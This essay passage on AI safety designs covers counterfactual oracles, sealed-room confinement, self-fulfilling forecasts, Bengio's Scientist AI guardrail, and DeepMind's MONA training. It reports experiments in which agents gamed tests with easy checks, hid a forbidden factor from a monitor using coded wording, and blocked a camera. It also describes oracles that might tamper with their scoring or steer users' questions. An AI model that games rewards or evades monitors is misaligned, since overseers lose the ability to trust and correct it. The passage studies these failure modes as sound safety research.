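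The diagram for the counterfactual oracle shows the world twice, once as it is and once as it would be if nobody read the answer. The answer affects the actual world, since people read it and react, but the reward depends only on the imagined world, which the answer can't affect. The oracle can therefore influence the actual world but has no incentive to push it in any particular direction. Cohen and colleagues' diagram of the sealed room breaks the path from answer to reward at a different place. Messages can affect the outside world once the operator leaves, but no arrow leads from the outside world to the rewards of that episode.

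Cohen and colleagues caution that all such diagrams describe how the reward really arises, while the system acts on what it has learned about its reward. The memory-tampering problem shows that the two can differ.

### Objections to oracles

In the profit example only one forecast makes itself true, but in other cases several may. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. An oracle that takes the effects of its forecast into account has to choose between them, and if it chooses by accuracy, it favours whichever future is easier to predict. Suppose that forecasts of "80% chance of A" and "30% chance of A" would each make themselves correct. Under a logarithmic scoring rule the first has an average loss of 0.72 bits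 and the second 0.88, so the oracle chooses the first, whatever A is. Rubi and Johannes fear that the most predictable futures may be very bad ones.

They also give reasons to think the problem may be milder in practice. An oracle that learned to report its honest estimates, without calculating which report scores best, would have no preference between the two forecasts. Honest reporting is the simpler policy and scores just as well on historical data, so training may well produce it. A forecast also comes true only if people go along with it, and they rarely do when they can see that the outcome would be bad for them. One exception is a falling market, where each investor may do well to sell even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

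Hiding an answer gives no protection if the same information gets out another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people will resist doing so, since they asked because they wanted to know, and they may rephrase the question. The design can also fail without anyone breaking this rule, when two companies each have an oracle. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast will stay hidden but that the public will read the other's. In the profit example, each would then forecast 4.2 plus 60% of the other's figure. If both start at 6 and keep adjusting to each other, they move to 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5, and eventually settle at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to rule out. To prevent this, Rubi and Johannes would have each oracle describe a world in which no oracle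 can exist, but they don't know how to train one for that, because no real question gets settled in such a world.

An oracle might also affect its reward by routes other than its answer, such as tampering with the program that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the confinement is perfect and that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the scoring program. To enforce confinement, Cohen and colleagues propose a room made of a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer runs offline on an operating system that has been mathematically proved correct. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. Confinement does not help against a non-myopic oracle, which tries to be accurate over all the questions it will ever receive. Such an oracle has a reason to shape its answers so that people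 ask it easier questions, and Rubi and Johannes know of no reliable way to test for this.

These designs are also least useful where people most need advice. A counterfactual oracle can usefully answer "Will this medical treatment work?" only if doctors test the treatment on the occasions when the answer is hidden, which means running a trial without seeing the oracle's prediction. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a climate policy whose success would show only after a hundred years. Debate avoids that wait by having two systems argue for different policies and rewarding them according to the user's verdict. But this replaces outcome feedback with reader feedback, and the persuasion experiments found that readers are poor at noticing false claims. For choices with quicker results, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that people fund both the research project that a low-bandwidth oracle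 recommends and one drawn at random from the same list, then reward the oracle for the difference.

### Scientist AI and the return of the loop

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a predictor whose answers would not need to be hidden, because it would have no goals. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give replies that people like, and he believes both stages give them unintended goals. His alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Like a weather model, it would forecast without preferring one outcome to another.

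In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described a near-term use of the predictor as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a high estimate blocks the action. He also described turning the predictor itself into an agent. It would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out one that scores well. On the slow server, deleting old records might be 80% likely to free enough memory, but if the safety goal is to lose no data, the probability of achieving both goals is close to zero, so raising the connection limit scores higher.

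Bengio said that mathematics similar to that behind the predictor's safety can be used for the agent, but at the time of the interview he had not yet published the proofs for either. The guarantee he has in mind covers harm the AI does of its own accord, and it would not stop people from using the AI to do harm. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while a model at the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions.

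People disagree about whether an honest predictor remains safe once somebody acts on its answers. Some hold that a system is effectively an agent if people carry out its suggestions. Others reply that an agent changes its output depending on how people will respond, so as to reach the same end, while a truthful predictor gives the same answer however people intend to use it. For example, if the engineer announced that she would do the opposite of whatever she read, a system designed to get the connection limit raised would advise lowering it. An honest predictor would still give the same estimates of what each setting would do.

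That reply is persuasive for a single question. It is weaker if a program puts the question to the predictor, carries out the best-rated action, adds the result to the next question and repeats this 720 times a day. Together, the program and the predictor form a closed loop that pursues the user's goal by trial and error, even if the predictor has no goals of its own. The lack of feedback no longer provides protection, and safety depends on whether the probabilities are honest and whether the safety goal covers what matters. Some defenders of the predictor accept that such a loop could become dangerous, but consider a one-off plan much less worrying.

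### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried a related separation when training agents that act in several steps. They call their method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so a system can learn an opening move that is useful only because it makes a later cheat possible. MONA rewards each step separately, without counting later rewards. An overseer, either a person or a model, scores each step by how well it seems to prepare for what comes next. The system learns only to take steps the overseer approves of, so the foresight comes from the overseer.

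Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small test settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward if it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. In the second, a model that assessed loan applications learned to use coded wording to hide a forbidden consideration from its monitor. In the third, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera watched, and it learned to block the camera so that it could push in more. With MONA, the systems did not learn these tricks, although the overseer had no special ability to detect them.

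A system trained with MONA can't discover a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, the kind of strategy that outcome feedback is best at revealing. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a system rewarded for approval can still learn to look good to the overseer. Like the sealed room, MONA replaces slow feedback from the world with fast feedback from a judge, so its results depend on how good the judge is. It changes only training, so once in use, an agent trained with it can read logs and test results like any other agent.

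### When an ordinary chat system lacks outcome feedback

An ordinary chat assistant follows none of these designs, but it may still receive no outcome feedback because nobody has connected it to a source of it. This lasts only while four conditions hold.

1. *It has no memory.* A single long conversation also counts as a memory if the reader returns to it later with a result.
2. *Its developer doesn't train it on outcomes.* Conversation logs contain remarks such as "that fixed it", so a developer who trains on them may pass on outcomes without ever having set out to collect them.
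3. *It has no search that returns traces of its own advice.* One post on a public forum about what the assistant suggested and how it went is enough to break this condition.
4. *Nobody pays readers to report.* A company that uses an assistant for maintenance could require its engineers to record the outcome of every suggestion in a standard form and paste it into the next conversation.

These conditions limit what a system can learn from the effects of its advice, but they don't restrict its motives. A chat system could meet all four and still have picked up an unwanted goal in training. Boxed myopic AI fails the first condition because it remembers every episode, but the argument for its safety doesn't depend on forgetting.

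The conditions also differ in who can check them. A developer can confirm from its own records whether its product has a memory, what data went into training and which pages a search tool may open. It can't see a customer's instructions to her staff, and it would have to search the conversations to find the pasted reports.
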